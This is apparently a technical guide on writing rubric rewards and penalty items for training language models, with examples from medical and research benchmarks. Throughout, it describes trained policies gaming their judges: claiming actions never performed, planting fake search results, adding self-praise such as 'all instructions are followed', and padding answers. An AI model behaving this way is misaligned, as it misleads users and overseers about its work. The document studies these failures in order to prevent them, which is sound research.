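### How accurate judges are on penalty items

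The best available figures on judges' errors still come from Mahmoud and colleagues and cover 1,000 medical prompts and 1,000 science prompts. "Wrongly met" is the share of all verdicts in which the judge found a criterion met but at least two of the three stronger models did not.

| Judge | Medical: agreement | Medical: wrongly met | Science: agreement | Science: wrongly met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
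| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 84.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

These are shares of all verdicts, so they understate how often a judge passes a criterion that the answer fails. The untrained medical policy met about 30 percent of its criteria by weight. If the answers here met roughly the same share, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly passed about half of the medical criteria that the answers failed.

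The figures are weak evidence about penalty items. Every weight was positive, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not report errors separately for absence-based criteria, which made up only 8.6 percent of the weight in the rubrics they sampled. If those criteria account for a similar share of the verdicts, a judge could get nearly all of them wrong and still agree with the majority about 90 percent of the time.

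The comparison with human experts also covered only items with positive weights. Medical and science experts labeled about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in each field. The three stronger models and GPT-OSS-120B scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which gives passes and failures equal importance and has a maximum of 100. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. These scores can't show whether any of the models applies a deduction as a physician would.

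Without such a test, one can only reason about what a lenient judge would do. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers recommend naproxen, and that the judge wrongly marks an item "met" in 20 percent of the cases where it is not met, but never makes the opposite error. If the item gives credit for avoiding naproxen, 2 of the 10 faulty answers get credit they should not, and the 90 sound answers are unaffected. If the item deducts for recommending naproxen, the judge penalizes all 10 faulty answers but also 18 of the 90 sound ones. Sound answers then receive 18 of the 28 deductions, which bears on how large the penalty should be.

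This assumes that a lenient judge marks items "met" too readily. The judge might instead favor the answer, in which case it would overlook the naproxen under either wording. The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B can't distinguish these habits, because marking an item with a positive weight "met" also favors the answer. An author can check by having the judge grade a few dozen answers under both wordings, which should produce opposite verdicts. If the judge often marks both wordings "met" for the same answer, it is marking items "met" too readily. If it finds no fault under either wording in answers known to have one, it is favoring the answer.

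Overall agreement is a poor guide because most faults are rare. A judge that never noticed naproxen would still be right about 90 of the 100 answers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects on each checklist item, measured against trusted labels. For a penalty item, this requires labeling enough faulty answers by hand to count how many the judge misses.

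### Testing the draft on adversarial answers

Those faulty answers can come from the search that Yang and colleagues automated in RubricArmor, where a model writes answers meant to get full marks while failing the task. A model looking for faults can invent them, and a penalty based on an invented fault will punish good answers, so RubricArmor includes several checks. The attacking model's instructions state that a valid alternative or a missing optional detail is not a substantial failure. The call that checks whether a claimed defect is real and serious is given the task, the answer and the claim, but not the rubric or the score.

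The repair step calls for the smallest change that would catch this failure and similar ones. RubricArmor keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing call shows that the other valid criteria are intact. Partly as a result, rubrics hardly grow. On one group of test sets, the average rose from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

Writing out the bad answer matters. In one variant, Yang and colleagues let the model describe possible defects without producing an answer that had them, then based the repairs on those descriptions. Average accuracy at picking the better of two answers fell from 77.1 to 71.7 percent. On a set of difficult chat questions it fell to 69.1 percent, below the 74.7 percent for rubrics with no repairs. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs for unconfirmed defects can penalize valid answers. A rubric author who lists possible faults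 from memory also risks penalizing valid answers.

The repaired rubrics also performed well in training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a 7-billion-parameter policy won 39.6 percent of comparisons against a reference model when trained on RubricArmor's rubrics, and 40.0 percent when trained on rubrics from the strongest rival method. After a correction for answer length, RubricArmor led by 33.6 to 31.9 percent, so less of its gain came from longer answers. On a difficult subset of HealthBench, RubricArmor had the highest average score for all three policies tested, but for two of them another method's rubrics gave better factual accuracy.

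RubricArmor does not use deductions, so these results don't cover them. If a rubric includes deductions, its author should also search for good answers that lose points. For the ibuprofen rubric, these could include an answer that names naproxen to warn against it, or one that mentions milk only to say that it won't heal the stomach. If either loses points, the author can reword the item before the policy learns to leave out the warning.

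## Penalties for unsupported claims and for actions never performed

To catch falsehoods that the rubric's author didn't predict, the judge needs a procedure for deciding whether a statement is supported. The procedure should require evidence for claims about the world, and a record of the work when an assistant says that it has searched a database or run a test.

### Splitting an answer into claims

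Checking an answer starts with listing its claims, because one sentence can mix true and false ones. "Ibuprofen often irritates the stomach, and warm milk heals the lining within days" contains two claims, and a judge who rules on the whole sentence may pass it because the first half is true. Each claim on the list should make sense by itself, so "it heals within days" becomes "warm milk heals the stomach lining within days". Hedges have to stay in, because "alcohol may cause stomach pain" needs much less support than "alcohol is causing this pain".

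Advice such as "ask a pharmacist" is neither true nor false, so it doesn't belong on the list of claims. But advice and questions often contain claims. For example, "Have you tried warm milk, which heals the lining?" contains the claim that milk heals the lining. If the list leaves out questions, a policy can learn to put its doubtful claims in them. Each claim should appear only once, or a policy could improve its record by repeating a true one.

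### Deciding what counts as support

A rubric that penalizes unsupported claims has to specify what the judge should check each claim against. Whatever the rubric specifies, the judge will miss some unsupported claims and penalize some sound ones.

| Support | What the judge does | Bad claims it misses | Good claims it penalizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cited source | Opens the source and looks for the claim | Claims from an unreliable source | Common knowledge without a citation |
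| A reference answer | Looks for the claim in an expert's answer | Inventions, if claims missing from the reference pass | Facts the expert left out, if missing claims fail |
| The judge's knowledge | Relies on what it learned in training | Plausible inventions on obscure subjects | Recent or surprising facts |

The rubrics in ResearchQA, a benchmark of about 21,400 research questions, combine facts from published surveys, criteria based on a model's own knowledge, and checks on citations, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An answer's score is the share of about 7.5 criteria that it meets, so an unsupported claim that none of them covers does not lower the score.

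Citations are a weak safeguard if the judge never opens the source. Sharma and colleagues give their judge the research report and one criterion, and tell it to rely only on what the report contains. The judge can check that a sentence cites a paper, but not whether the paper supports the sentence. A policy trained on this reward could attach a real, well-known paper to any claim. To prevent that, the judge needs the text of the source and should have to quote the passage that supports the claim. Even without having to check sources, judges in their benchmark disagreed with human graders slightly more often about references than about most other kinds of criteria.

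A judge that checks claims against a reference answer needs three verdicts: supported, contradicted and not found. A contradicted claim deserves a penalty. A claim that isn't in the reference may be invented, or it may be a useful fact that the expert didn't think of, so it should get a second check, against a source or by a stronger judge.

A reference may help a judge less than expected. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans and usually showed the judge a reference plan. In one comparison, a stronger judge found that a policy trained this way met 21.7 percent of the criteria, compared with 20.0 percent for a policy trained without the reference. But the training judge already had a rubric drawn from the same research paper as the reference, so it needed the reference less than a judge checking arbitrary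 claims would.

A rubric author who knows which facts matter can state them in the penalty item. In Sharma and colleagues' tests with yes-or-no verdicts, short examples inside a criterion raised the judges' agreement with human graders by one to three points out of 100. When a language model expanded each criterion with more detail, agreement fell by about 20 points. A rubric author who wants to add facts should therefore add a few by hand.

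### Turning the verdicts into a penalty

Once each claim has a verdict, the rubric can deduct a fixed amount if any claim is unsupported, an amount for each unsupported claim, or an amount proportional to the share of claims that are unsupported. The table applies all three methods to invented answers about the ibuprofen question.

| Answer | Claims | Unsupported | Fixed (−8) | Count (−2 each) | Share (−8 × share) |
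|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer with the milk claim | 4 | 1 | −8 | −2 | −2 |
| The same, plus six trivial truths | 10 | 1 | −8 | −2 | −0.8 |
| Long answer with several inventions | 20 | 5 | −8 | −10 | −2 |

The fixed penalty is the same for one invention as for five, so an answer that already contains one can add more without losing further points. Padding can reduce a penalty based on the share of claims that are unsupported. Adding six statements such as "ibuprofen is a painkiller" cuts it from 2 points to 0.8, though the milk claim is still there. This penalty is also the same for the first and third answers, because a quarter of the claims in each are unsupported. That is a serious weakness against coverage-seeking, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers satisfying more coverage items contained more false claims at about the same error rate, and the share-based penalty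 would barely rise.

The count of unsupported claims distinguishes these answers, but a policy can lower it by making fewer claims, including true ones, which may leave out detail the user needs. It can also write vaguely: "Some people find milk soothing" is easier to defend than a claim about healing, even if the reader draws the same conclusion.

Sharma and colleagues report figures for two commercial research systems that differ much more in their number of bad citations than in their error rates. Gemini's system produced 111 citations with 81 percent accuracy, and Perplexity's produced 31 with 90 percent accuracy. Gemini's reports therefore contained about 21 bad citations to Perplexity's 3, seven times as many, though its error rate was only about twice as high. They also contained about 90 good citations to Perplexity's 28. Someone who will check every citation may prefer the longer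 list, but it is riskier for someone who will repeat the claims unchecked.

The judge's mistakes also affect the three methods differently. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound claims, independently of one another. An answer with 4 sound claims then has a 19 percent chance of having at least one rejected, and an answer with 20 has a 64 percent chance. With the fixed penalty, the longer answer usually loses 8 points even though it is entirely correct. With the count, the longer answer loses 2 points on average and the shorter one loses 0.4. With the share, both lose 0.4 on average.

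A reasonable default is to count only unsupported claims that could change what the reader does or believes about the question, and to have a second judge confirm that each is unsupported before deducting points. If the penalty depends on the share of claims that are unsupported, leaving out trivial claims also makes it harder to dilute the penalty by padding the answer with them.

### Negative criteria in research rubrics

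Checking every claim takes a lot of work, so rubrics for research and professional work mostly use penalty items for likely errors instead.

Akyürek and colleagues asked lawyers and finance professionals to decide how severe an error was before setting its weight. Minor problems and tangents lost 1 to 3 points, incorrect facts and misleading reasoning lost 4 to 7, and errors that make an answer invalid or harmful lost 8 to 10. Of the two rubrics they print in full, the finance rubric, about a bank's liquidity, has 17 criteria, none of them negative, and the legal rubric, for the New Hampshire wiretapping case, has 23, including two negative ones. Two rubrics out of 1,100 are too few to estimate the overall share of negative criteria, but they show that an expert can write a long rubric with almost no defense against unsupported claims.

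One of the two negative criteria is the item about State v. Gerring, which Akyürek and colleagues class under legal accuracy and place in the middle band of severity. The other, in the most severe band, applies if the answer mentions pretrial motions or defenses such as suppression of evidence. A mention is enough to trigger either penalty, whether or not the claim has support. An answer explaining why suppression would not help this client therefore loses as many points as one recommending it.

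Sharma and colleagues' rubrics also contain negative criteria for factual errors, and their judge can return "partially satisfied", which counts as half, so a report that partly commits a −4 fault loses 2 points. For a second set of results, they used yes-or-no scoring and turned every "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied". This makes coverage items stricter, as they intended, but penalty items more lenient, because a partial fault no longer loses any points. An author who converts three verdicts into two should count partial faults as "satisfied".

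Neither benchmark's results show how often models triggered the negative criteria. Akyürek and colleagues give scores by category, but their formula credits an answer for each fault it avoids, so a good score for legal accuracy could come from correct statements or from avoiding the listed errors. Sharma and colleagues break down failures by category, but they count any verdict of "not satisfied" as a failure. On a penalty item, that verdict means the report avoided the fault, so unless they reversed it for those items, their breakdown counts some good behavior as failure.

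The published figures on judges also don't report penalty items separately. On 101 of the legal and finance tasks, o4-mini agreed with experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other (0.603 and 0.589 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance). These rubrics can include penalty items, but Akyürek and colleagues pooled the verdicts on all items.

Goel and colleagues penalize unsupported claims without using negative weights. The judge grades each research plan on ten criteria and, for each one, lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violates. A single violation voids the credit for that criterion, which is worth a tenth of the score. One guideline forbids "claims of handling something without doing so". For example, one criterion requires a system for improving software documentation to be fully automated. Stating only that "the system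 will be fully automated" addresses the criterion, but should earn no credit under the guidelines because it doesn't explain how.

A smaller policy trained with the criteria and the guidelines produced plans that met 29.7 percent of criteria, compared with 19.8 percent when the judge in training checked only whether the plan addressed each criterion, and 12.0 percent with no training. Goel and colleagues removed all seven guidelines at once, so the gain can't be credited to the rule about empty claims. The stronger judge that produced these scores also applied the guidelines, which favors the policy trained on them.

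The policy also learned to get around the guideline, which is part of a rule requiring detailed, specific solutions. Later in training, its plans filled up with superfluous details. The training judge's scores on that rule kept improving, but those from a stronger judge, Claude-4-Sonnet, stopped improving at about step 140. Goel and colleagues suspect that the extra details misled the training judge. A penalty for empty claims can therefore encourage padding if the judge accepts any detail as proof that the plan addresses the problem.

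### Why the final text can't prove an action

If a plan promises that "the system will be fully automated," the judge can check whether the plan explains how. When an assistant claims to have already done something, however, the evidence is usually outside the answer.

An assistant with access to a database of drug interactions might end two separate runs with the sentence "I checked the database and found no problem," having searched the database only in the first. A judge who reads only the final text has no basis for scoring the sentence differently in the two runs. A coverage item such as "says that it checked for interactions" rewards both runs, and a penalty item for the same sentence punishes both. A reward based on that text can therefore make the sentence more or less common, but it doesn't train the policy to search first.

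The evidence the judge needs depends on the action:

- For a search or a sent message, the judge needs the tool log, a record of each tool the assistant used and what came back.
- For a test, it needs the log and the order of events, because a test that ran before the last edit says nothing about the final version.
- For a task reported as complete, it needs the finished files or the state of the system, and preferably a fresh test.
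- For a claim that the answer follows every instruction, it needs only the instructions and the answer.

### Matching statements to a tool log

Suppose the person with the stomach ache has connected a pharmacy account to the assistant, which replies:

"I checked your medication list, which shows ibuprofen and lisinopril. I searched the interaction database and found no problem with taking them together. I calculated that you take 8,400 mg of ibuprofen a week. I've sent your pharmacist a message asking about another painkiller."

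The judge takes each statement about a completed action and looks for the matching entry in the log.

| Statement | Tool log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the medication list | List opened: ibuprofen 400 mg three times a day, lisinopril 10 mg once a day | Performed |
| Searched the interaction database | Search timed out, no results | Attempted, but not completed |
| Calculated the weekly dose | No entry | No tool needed; 400 × 3 × 7 = 8,400 is correct |
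| Sent the pharmacist a message | Draft saved, not sent | Not performed |

Two of the four statements deserve a penalty, but a careless judge could pass both because the log contains a search and a message. The judge has to compare these statements with the log on what the assistant did, what it acted on, and whether it succeeded. A model can do simple arithmetic without a tool, so a missing log entry for the calculation doesn't show that it skipped the work. The judge should check the result instead.

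The reply's "no problem" is also false, because ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and the combination can harm the kidneys. This is a separate fault, since the claim would still be wrong if the search had worked. Akyürek and colleagues tell their experts not to penalize the same mistake twice, and a rubric writer can follow that rule here by making one item about the search and another about the interaction.

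A suitable penalty item would be "states that a search, test, message or other tool-based action was completed, when the log shows no successful attempt". The program that runs the tools should write the log, and the judge should receive it separately from the answer. If both arrive as one block of text, a policy can learn to put fake search results in its answer.

A policy can still get around the penalty. It can run a pointless search to put an entry in the log, so the judge must compare what the assistant searched for with what it says it checked. It can replace "I searched the database" with "after careful review", which matches no particular action. It can also stop reporting its actions, and then the person with the stomach ache would never learn that the interaction search had failed. To discourage this, the rubric's author can add a coverage item, "tells the user that the interaction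 search did not work", that applies only when the log shows a failure. The policy can't earn those points with stock text, because the judge can check the log to see which search failed.

### Answers that grade themselves

A policy can fool the judge with a self-assessment, even though the judge has all the evidence it needs to check it. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, to follow long and complicated instructions. The reward was 1 if the judge found every criterion met and 0 otherwise. Early in their experiments, the policy began to add statements such as "all instructions are followed", and the judge gave it undeserved credit.

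He et al. trained the judge on human experts' verdicts, which raised its F1 agreement with held-out human labels from 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect. They also added two criteria to every rubric. The judge checks whether the model gave "a clean response without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation" and whether the response is complete, with no cut-off last sentence.

The printed examples show what the policy did without these changes. One user asks for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed party with only five exclamation points. The policy trained with the original judge writes an invitation with 14. Its answer then gives the total as five, and it rewrites the invitation repeatedly until the text breaks off. The policy trained with the improved judge uses ten, which still breaks the rule, but its answer includes no claim about the count. A short program that counts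 exclamation points would catch both errors.

Another example compares policies trained with and without the two added criteria. A kindergarten teacher asks for jokes about numbers. The policy trained without the criteria follows almost every joke with a note about the instructions that joke meets. It then claims to have revised the second joke to mention the number 3, although the original already mentioned it twice. The policy trained with the criteria writes five jokes and nothing else.

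Unlike the log check, the first added criterion doesn't require the judge to decide whether the self-assessment is true. This is sensible, because a user who asked for jokes gains nothing from a note saying that the jokes meet the requirements, even if the note is accurate. But a judge might not consider the single sentence "all instructions are followed" to be "very verbose", so the criterion could miss it. A stricter item would apply to any statement about how well the answer meets the instructions, unless the user asked for one.

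The size of the penalty also matters. In He and colleagues' set-up, a response that fails the added criterion gets no reward. In a rubric that sums points, the same item might deduct 5 points while the self-praise leads the judge to award 10 more on other items, so the policy would keep writing the self-praise.

He and colleagues say that the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with examples and give no rate. The trained policy's average score on their benchmark rose from 51.4 to 58.1 percent, but that gain reflects the whole method and can't be attributed to the two criteria. A keyword search for self-assessment, like the one Wang and colleagues used, would measure the rate if it were run on answers from policies trained with and without the added criteria. Someone would also have to read a sample of the answers to find self-praise that the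 keywords miss.

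## Penalties for excess length and irrelevant content

A true statement can still make an answer worse if the reader doesn't need it. Checks against sources and tool logs won't catch an unneeded history of ibuprofen, because it is accurate. The table compares four tools for handling excess length and irrelevant content, with examples for the ibuprofen question.

| Tool | Example of a rule | What it catches | What it misses | How a policy can get round it |
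|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness item | −4: gives the same piece of advice more than once | Repetition | New material that nobody needs | Pads with something different each time |
| Length formula | Subtract a fixed amount per character | All added text, in proportion | Short irrelevant remarks | Cuts explanations and keeps bare mentions |
| Token limit | Cut the answer off at 4,096 tokens | Extreme length | Padding below the limit | Fills the space it has with easy points |
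| Relevance item | −4: includes a sentence about the history of ibuprofen | That material, however short | Any other digression | Digresses about something else |

A program can count characters or tokens without error, but the conciseness and relevance items need a judge.

### Items on conciseness

An item can describe the harm that extra text does rather than just call the answer "overly verbose". *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives an example from HealthBench, where a user writes only "My baby has a fever." Under one physician-written criterion, the emergency referral "should not be overly verbose, unclear, or indirect", because that could distract the user from seeking care. A policy trained on summed criteria replied in 10,890 characters and failed the criterion. A policy trained on a different reward passed, though its reply was still long at 5,277 characters.

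In another answer from the same study, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. A rubric author can address this with a coverage item about placement, such as "tells the user to call emergency services in the first two sentences". A policy can't earn those points by appending text, but it could learn to open every answer with an emergency warning, so the item belongs only in rubrics for real emergencies.

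Conciseness items have two weaknesses that better wording won't fix. Each item is all or nothing, so an answer that has already failed it can grow longer without further penalty. The items are also summed with all the others, so gains elsewhere can outweigh them. In the car-accident rubric, whose weights add up to 233, a −10 item for verbosity would take off about 4 points out of 100. In the edit test, adding correct material that no criterion asked for raised medical rewards by 22.7 points on average, so a policy could incur the penalty and still earn a much higher reward.

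### Adjusting the score for length

A formula can make every extra character count. The best-known one comes from HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 clinicians' queries with physician-written rubrics. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model from the South Korean company NAVER, gives the formula as

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

Here $s$ is the ordinary rubric score, $\ell$ is the length of the final answer in characters, and $c$ is 0.0000294. Each additional 1,000 characters lowers the adjusted score by 2.94 points on a 100-point scale. A 2,000-character answer keeps its ordinary score, and shorter answers receive a higher one.

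Suppose two answers to a clinician's question earn 15 and 17 of a rubric's 25 points.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted score | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| Length in characters | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Adjustment | +1.5 | −11.8 |
| Adjusted score | 61.5 | 56.2 |

The long answer has 4,500 more characters, so it would need a lead of more than 13.2 points to stay ahead, but it led by only 8.

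*InclusionMed* (2026) combines several medical benchmarks into one index. It adjusts every grade for length before averaging and clips only the final mean, so an answer whose score has already reached zero still loses points for extra length.

The value of $c$ is an estimate of how much verbosity raises the score. OpenAI obtained it by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitting a straight line. A model that writes more and gains points at the usual rate ends up with about the same adjusted score. So $c$ doesn't measure how much a busy clinician minds the extra reading, and a rubric author who cares about that has to judge it separately.

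The estimated length penalty also varies a lot between rubrics. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points per 500 characters on HealthBench Professional, 2.99 on HealthBench, 3.92 on its harder subset HealthBench Hard, and only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses criteria that physicians agreed on. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) fitted its own line and got 2.9 points per 500 characters. It makes no adjustment at 1,151 characters, the median length of ten models' default answers to its standardized clinical scenarios. Anyone with a rubric and a model can repeat this procedure, and the variation is a good reason to do so rather than reuse a penalty fitted to another rubric.

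OpenAI began reporting adjusted health scores in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 and recomputed the scores of earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, and that developers can use length to raise scores without making answers more useful or safer. Both cards print the adjusted score with the unadjusted score and mean length beside it. These are four of the models on HealthBench:

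| Model | Mean length | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

GPT-5.1 drops from first to last of the four models after adjustment. GPT-5.6 Sol moves from last to second, partly because its short answers gain 1.4 points. The adjustment doesn't always favor the model with shorter answers. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 wrote about 500 characters more than GPT-5.4 and still led by 3.7 points after adjustment.

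The *KMed-31B Technical Report* compares a policy trained on summed verdicts with one trained on a single overall rating. After 200 steps, the policy trained on summed verdicts wrote answers about twice as long.

| | Summed verdicts | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional, unadjusted | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted | 44.6 | 53.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, unadjusted | 56.2 | 50.5 |
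| HealthBench Hard, adjusted | 3.8 | 31.9 |

The KMed team chose the overall rating for its final model. That seems reasonable, but the 3.8 shows how poorly the formula works far from 2,000 characters. On HealthBench Hard, it would give 15.7 points to a blank answer that triggered no omission penalty. Few patients would be better off with a blank answer than with a long one that earned 56 points, so the adjusted score is a poor measure of usefulness when answers are extremely long or short. The evidence-traceable benchmark guards against one version of this problem by keeping any answer with a safety-critical error at zero, so brevity can't raise a dangerous answer's score.

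### What the formula would do in training

OpenAI and the KMed team used the formula to report results. If an author subtracts it from a training reward instead, GRPO removes part of it. With $\bar{\ell}$ for the group's mean length, and without clipping or division by the standard deviation, the advantage becomes

$$A_j = (R_j - \bar{R}) - c\,(\ell_j - \bar{\ell})$$

The 2,000 disappears because it adds the same amount to every answer in the group. Only the slope $c$ affects what the policy learns. An answer gains by being shorter than the others, whether they average 1,000 characters or 10,000.

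Under a length penalty with slope $c$, adding text to meet a criterion worth a share $w$ of the positive points raises the score whenever that text is shorter than $w/c$ characters. In the ibuprofen rubric, the item on other causes of stomach pain is worth 0.30, so at HealthBench Professional's slope a policy could add up to 10,200 characters to meet it and still raise its score. The padded answer would still easily rank first at that slope.

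At HealthBench Professional's length-penalty slope, a bare mention of 100 characters loses 0.3 points, far less than such mentions earned in the edit test on medical answers. A steeper slope would change that, but it would also reward the policy more for cutting explanations and keeping only the list of names, because an explanation that earns nothing beyond the mention adds to the penalty with every sentence.

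Developers can also tailor answers to the formula directly. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system made of several cooperating agents, whose developers told it to write 2,000 to 3,000 characters because of the adjustment. Its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which is worth 4.7 points even if the content is no better. (OpenAI gives the models it tests no details of the penalty in their prompts.) Across 525 answers, the developers had found that those under 2,000 characters scored worst, with a mean of 0.47, compared with 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters. They attributed the low scores to dropped rubric points. But the answers responded to different questions, so the comparison can't show how much shortening any one answer would lower its score.

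### Limits on tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and every training run has some limit on how many the policy may write. Text beyond the limit never reaches the judge, so a policy loses any points that it would have earned there. Below the limit, padding costs nothing. Some training programs therefore add a gradual deduction before the cut-off. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the limit was 8,192 tokens and the deduction for an answer of $T$ tokens above 4,096 was

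$$0.5 \times \frac{T - 4096}{4096}$$

At roughly four characters per token, this penalty deducts about 3 points per 1,000 characters, nearly the same rate as HealthBench Professional's formula, but it starts at around 16,000 characters instead of 2,000. Answers from the medical policy trained on summed criteria averaged 11,700 characters, so a typical answer lost nothing. HealthBench Professional's formula would have deducted 28.5 points from an answer of that length.

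The researchers then tested whether length was the problem by halving the token limit to 4,096 while keeping the criteria and the summed reward the same. They measured appropriateness, their term for the score on HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, which the policy was never trained on. Answers became 42 percent shorter, but appropriateness barely changed.

| Medical policy | Mean length | Appropriateness | Rubric coverage |
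|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3,000 | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Summed criteria | 11,700 | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Summed criteria, half the token limit | 6,800 | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Overall rating of the same criteria | 10,700 | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The gain of 1.1 points is smaller than the variation of about 2 points between repeated runs. Scores from a second judge, from the same family as the training judge, fell slightly. Shortening the answers did not by itself restore the decision that the policy had missed or buried under other advice. This makes sense because the length limit doesn't change the value of each criterion, so a policy with half the space still scores best by meeting the easy ones.

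The policy trained on an overall rating also supports this conclusion. It wrote almost as much as the policy trained on sums but scored about 10 points higher on appropriateness. In KMed, by contrast, training on an overall rating roughly halved the length. The two projects used different base models, judges and prompts, and neither isolated the reason for the difference.

Length may still matter despite this test. Answers of 6,800 characters are still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and long enough to bury an instruction to call 911. A limit near 3,000 characters might have helped more. A limit also doesn't teach the policy what to cut, since it treats the emergency referral and the twelfth possible diagnosis alike. The result is therefore evidence against relying on a token limit, but it provides little evidence about a penalty for irrelevant material.

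### Items on relevance

In the same study, the researchers also added a fixed relevance criterion to every medical rubric, based on whether the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, recovering 29 percent of the loss from training, compared with 4 percent for the token limit. Coverage did not fall. The answers still averaged 10,600 characters, so the improvement can't have come mainly from brevity.

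The criterion had a large weight, equal to the rubric's total points divided by the number of groups the researchers had sorted its criteria into. In the car-accident rubric, that is about 58 points, compared with 10 for the list of urgent warning signs. A relevance item worth 5 points probably wouldn't have the same effect.

The edit test shows which incentives the new criterion changed:

| Edit to the answer | Original rubric | With the added criterion |
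|---|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analyzing it | +7.3 | +3.0 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −4.6 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.5 |

Bare mentions still earned credit, but less than half as much as before, and including the needless test now lowered the score. Deleting the key recommendation still barely affected the score. A relevance item can reduce some of the content that hides the important advice, but it can't make the policy include that advice.

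There are two reasons to discount the gain in appropriateness. The added criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, as the researchers point out, so the policy was training on something close to its test. The training judge also applied the criterion badly. It found the criterion unmet in 54.0 percent of the untrained model's answers, but a stronger model rejected 52.0 percent of a sample of those verdicts as unwarranted. If that sample is typical, more than a quarter of the untrained model's answers lost the credit unfairly. The judge also failed 56.3 percent of paraphrases that kept the original content.

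Narrower wording should help, because the criterion combined three demands. For the ibuprofen question, the broad item "includes a sentence that would not change what this person does or watches for" gives the judge one thing to look for and a sentence to quote. A policy might respond by tying each digression to the user, as in "since you take ibuprofen every day, you may like to know that chemists discovered it in the 1960s". The item still applies to that sentence, but a judge who asks only whether the answer is "about" the user's situation might pass it.

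Items that name the irrelevant material, such as *PRBench*'s deduction for discussing corporate spin-offs, work best for digressions that the rubric writer has already seen in the policy's answers. After a trial run, someone can read fifty answers, list the recurring digressions, and write an item for each. The broad item on irrelevant content then has to catch any new ones.

### When the user wants breadth

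A researcher who asks for a survey of methods wants the obscure ones too, so material that would be padding in medical advice may be the point of the answer. Suppose a survey rubric gives 2.5 points for each of 40 studies. At the slope of HealthBench Professional's length penalty, describing one study properly in 900 characters would incur a 2.6-point penalty. A policy would therefore lose reward by describing the study but gain reward by only naming it, which is useless to a reader who needs to know what the study found.

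Evidence of this trade-off comes from ResearchQA, the benchmark of research questions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a reward that gives credit for a group of criteria only when the answer meets all of them, which discourages long lists of loosely related facts. In medicine this raised appropriateness. On ResearchQA, models trained with it scored lower than those trained with the summed reward, at 61.1 versus 62.9 for the smaller model and 64.9 versus 65.8 for the larger one. The policy tended to summarize the main methods and sometimes left out niche cases. The differences are small, and one of the three runs with the smaller model showed none. Still, a direct length penalty could plausibly do more harm, since it would apply even to text about studies that the rubric asks for.

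For surveys, a rubric author can penalize repetition and studies outside the question instead of length. If the rubric must limit length, the deduction should start only above the length of a good expert survey. Raising the 2,000 in HealthBench Professional's formula wouldn't achieve this in GRPO training, because that number cancels out. The rule needs a threshold below which length neither lowers nor raises the score.

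The length formula is also useful outside training for checking whether a particular kind of addition improves answers enough to justify the added length. The KMed team wrote a prompt that tells a model to ask about missing information that could change the answer and to point out mistaken premises. On HealthBench Professional, all four models they tried scored higher with the prompt, both before and after the length adjustment.

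## Setting the size of a penalty

A well-worded penalty item can still fail if it deducts too little. In the ibuprofen example, a −4 item for the milk claim left the padded answer in first place, while a −8 item put the short answer ahead. The same padding earned 6 points by listing other causes of stomach pain, so the penalty had to exceed 6 points to change the ranking.

A rubric author rarely knows exactly how many points a piece of padding will gain or lose. The same kind of addition can meet a coverage item in one answer and trigger a penalty in another, so the author has to estimate how likely each outcome is.

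### The break-even rule

Suppose a policy adds one claim to an answer. The claim has a chance $p$ of meeting a new coverage item worth $w$ points, and a chance $q$ of triggering a penalty of $v$ points. On average, the addition changes the answer's total by

$$p\,w - q\,v$$

The claim raises the expected score if $pw > qv$, so the penalty deters it only when $v > pw/q$. With $p = 0.3$, $w = 5$ and $q = 0.2$, the claim earns 1.5 points on average, and the penalty must exceed 7.5 points. A 5-point penalty, equal to the value of the coverage item, would subtract only 1 point on average, so the policy would still gain half a point per claim.

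This rule follows from the scoring formula rather than from experiments. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* similarly argues that a reminder to stay hydrated can earn as many points as a correct decision about urgency, though the reminder is far easier to produce. The paper adds that this argument concerns which behavior the reward favors and does not prove that training will produce it.

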